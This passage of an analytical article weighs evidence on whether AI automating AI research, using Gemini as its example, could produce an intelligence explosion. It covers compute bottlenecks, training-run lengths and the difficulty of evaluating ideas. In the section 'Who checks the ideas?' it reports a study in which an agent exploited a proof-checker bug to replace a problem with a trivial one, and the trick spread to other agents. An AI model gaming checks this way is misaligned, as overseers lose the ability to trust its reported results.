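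The paper accepts that research has diminishing returns but argues that AI could outweigh them. Keeping chips improving at their traditional pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training more human researchers takes years, whereas a company could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by moving chips from other work. This is a good argument for a large speed-up, but a weaker one for a lasting acceleration. A company can reassign its chips only once, and the next 18-fold increase in researchers would require 18 times as many chips or software 18 times as efficient. The paper also acknowledges that extra researchers speed up the thinking but not the experiments.

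The paper describes a more philosophical obstacle, the abstraction barrier. If developers trained a modern model only on scientific writing from before Newton, it probably could not derive general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. AI might similarly be unable to go far beyond the ideas people have given it. This limit would matter if the next Gemini needed a fundamentally new kind of network, but better kernels, settings and practice tasks require no new concepts.

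Legg and his co-authors think self-improvement could fizzle out fairly quickly or lead to growth that keeps accelerating, and they do not predict which. They want researchers to look for "recursive improvement scaling laws" that would show early on where the gains will level off. An earlier Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), called the evidence inconclusive but said returns to software research might be high enough for runaway growth, and advised preparing for it. In a survey it cited, the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level AI.

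### Who expects rapid acceleration?

Leaders of AI companies have used much stronger language. Sam Altman said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Hassabis has spoken of standing in its foothills, according to Axios. Dario Amodei prefers "the AI exponential". Taken literally, exponential growth has a constant doubling time, as when *r* is 1, whereas a mathematical singularity requires *r* to stay above 1. The executives probably didn't intend anything so precise, but ten doublings would take five years in the first case and less than three in the second.

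*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful case that progress could accelerate dramatically. Its co-authors include the eminent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper first estimates how many artificial researchers a company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and an agent uses roughly 500,000 on a research task that takes a person a working day. That gives 20 million researchers, an estimate that the paper says could be off by a factor of ten either way. Even two million would be vastly more than any laboratory employs, although OpenAI could not devote all of its capacity to research and still serve ChatGPT's users.

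They then average Ho and Whitfill's results for three kinds of AI and get an *r* of about 1.4. Software efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months. If AI took over the research and nothing else limited progress, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. (This isn't directly comparable to the simple model's 87%, which is for doublings of effort.) After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

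One input to the calculation is hard to believe, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though the same authors warn that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. The conclusion therefore still holds after this correction, but it would not hold if *r* were below 1, which is also consistent with the data.

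In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

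AI's results in mathematics are good evidence that it can solve problems people had considered out of reach. They are weaker evidence about the speed of AI research, because a computer can check a formal proof almost immediately, while a new way to train Gemini has to be tested in an expensive experiment. Patel's forecast is also mainly about capability, and Tadepalli found that capability was less likely than efficiency to hold back an explosion.

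### Who expects slower change?

Ege Erdil, who led the computer chess study with the lowest estimate of *r*, debated other AI researchers on Patel's podcast on 27 November. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. He is a sceptic only by the field's standards, because a 20% chance of such an upheaval within about two years is very high.

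Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with Patel more about AI's consequences than its abilities. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", published that month, they accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and that AI may take over AI research, but they don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They expect people and organisations to set the pace at which AI changes society. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

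If they are right about the gap, a self-improving Gemini would advance quickly in areas where a program can score its work and more slowly elsewhere. This is close to the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. But a narrow acceleration in AI research could still produce the methods that close the gap. The gap is therefore a good reason to doubt that acceleration in one field will spread immediately, but a weaker reason to think it never will.

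### Would compute hold it back?

Agents can suggest many ways to train Gemini, but Google still has to test them to find out which work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Laboratories evidently need far more trial and error than one would guess from the finished models.

How much this limits acceleration depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Suppose that research output is

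*F* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

where *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The number *ρ* describes how easily one can replace the other. If it is negative, laboratories need both, and unlimited labour can raise output only to (½)^(1/*ρ*). A *ρ* of −0.2 sets the limit at 2⁵, or 32 times today's output, while a *ρ* of −1 sets it at only twice.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a *ρ* of −0.2 as an example and gets a maximum speed-up of about 30 times. A year's progress would then take 12 days, so compute could rule out unlimited acceleration and still allow a very large speed-up. But nobody has a good estimate of *ρ*, which reflects how easily labour can replace compute, for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if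 *ρ* is negative, software alone could cause an explosion only if a fixed workforce of human researchers could also have caused one. Their attempt to measure how easily labour replaces compute was inconclusive, and the result depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also lets the final training run produce a better model. If Google can train a model twice as good on the same chips, it may need experiments twice as demanding to learn what works for that model, which would cancel the saving.

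Ho and Whitfill tried a middle case, in which extra labour always helps, but less and less without extra compute. Because compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, they divided every estimate of *r* by three. Even the most favourable estimate, 1.89 for language models, falls to about 0.63, which makes each doubling of effort take about 1.3 times as long as the last. This is the most serious objection to rapid acceleration, because it leads to a slowdown without assuming that AI is bad at research.

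As long as Google keeps buying more chips, Gemini could improve faster each year even if self-improvement on fixed hardware would gradually die out. Revenue from better models could also pay for more chips, creating a second feedback loop. But manufacturing and construction limit the speed of that loop, and Alphabet's negative free cash flow suggests that revenue was not yet paying for all the chips.

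### Could agents get around long training runs?

The largest training runs can take three months or more, and a faster research team doesn't make the chips run faster. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, then in 3.4 and then in 2.6. The third doubling would have to happen in less time than it now takes to train a single large model.

This isn't impossible, because a laboratory can improve a model without training a new one from scratch. It can do more post-training, give the model better tools or make it run on less compute, which immediately allows more agents to run on the same chips. Google may have made some of the Gemini 4 models this way. But such improvements may run out if they rely on abilities the base model already has.

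Another option is to shorten the runs. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that better algorithms have repeatedly made training and experiments more efficient, and argue that this could allow each run to be shorter than the last. If software became eight times as efficient, Google could train a model as good as Gemini 4 in an eighth of the time. Or it could use the whole gain to train a better model in the same time as before. Any gain used for speed can't also be used for quality, so long runs should slow an acceleration but not necessarily stop it.

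### Who checks the ideas?

Google DeepMind's own *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that checking ideas is the new obstacle to faster science, because agents make ideas abundant and easy to produce while testing them remains slow and expensive. In one of its examples, the microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Google's Co-Scientist agent proposed the same explanation within two days, but Penadés recognised it as correct only because his team had already done the experiments.

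AI research is easier to check than biology, because researchers can run experiments on computers instead of waiting for cells to grow. But agents can check the speed of a kernel far more easily than the general intelligence of a new Gemini model. Self-improvement could therefore be uneven, with the most progress on speed and cost and the least on decisions such as which kind of network to build.

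*From AGI to ASI* calls this the evaluation problem and describes it as one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. AI systems reach top scores on benchmarks faster than people can write new ones, and comparison with human answers stops working once the systems are better than people. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by learning from its own games. Its results could be judged perfectly because the rules of each game determine who has won.

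The paper also describes reward hacking in a study where a group of agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it. The example is encouraging about using AI to monitor AI, provided someone acts on the warnings. It also shows that even in mathematics, checks are reliable only when the checking software works.

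Reward hacking can also look exactly like an acceleration, because scores rise faster and faster as the agents become better at exploiting the test.

### What would Gemini's progress show?

The most useful thing to measure would be how quickly Google reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. If each halving takes less time than the last while the chips and staff devoted to research stay about the same, the case for rapid acceleration becomes much stronger. If halvings come faster only because Google doubles its research compute every year, they provide little evidence about self-improvement. Only Google could make this comparison, and it would need several halvings to be sure, because in the table above, an *r* of 0.8 and an *r* of 1.2 differ by less than two months at the second doubling, which could easily be luck.

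If the next Gemini's biggest advance comes from another, much larger pre-training run, compute still limits the pace of progress. A comparable advance from changes that agents discovered on small models would suggest that agents can get around the shortage of experiments. Karpathy's agent did this on a tiny scale, and a similar result on a full-sized Gemini would be strong evidence against the view that experiments have to grow with the models.

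Shorter gaps between new base models would be evidence of acceleration, as long as each model improved on the last by at least as much as before. Frequent releases wouldn't be evidence for either side.

If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, Gemini will improve much faster at coding and mathematics than at work that only people can judge. Steady gains at open-ended work on private tests, which agents can't practise on, would be evidence against their view. It would also be evidence against their view if customers gave Gemini longer and less clearly defined projects without having to correct it more often.

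Google could also repeat Cunningham and colleagues' calculation with its own records. It knows how much each new Gemini improved and could measure how much faster its researchers then worked. If the gain in productivity per point rose from 9% towards 15% over the next few models, the loop would be getting closer to sustaining itself. If the gain stayed near 9%, Gemini would still be speeding up the work on its successors, but Google would need ever more chips or people to keep progress accelerating.
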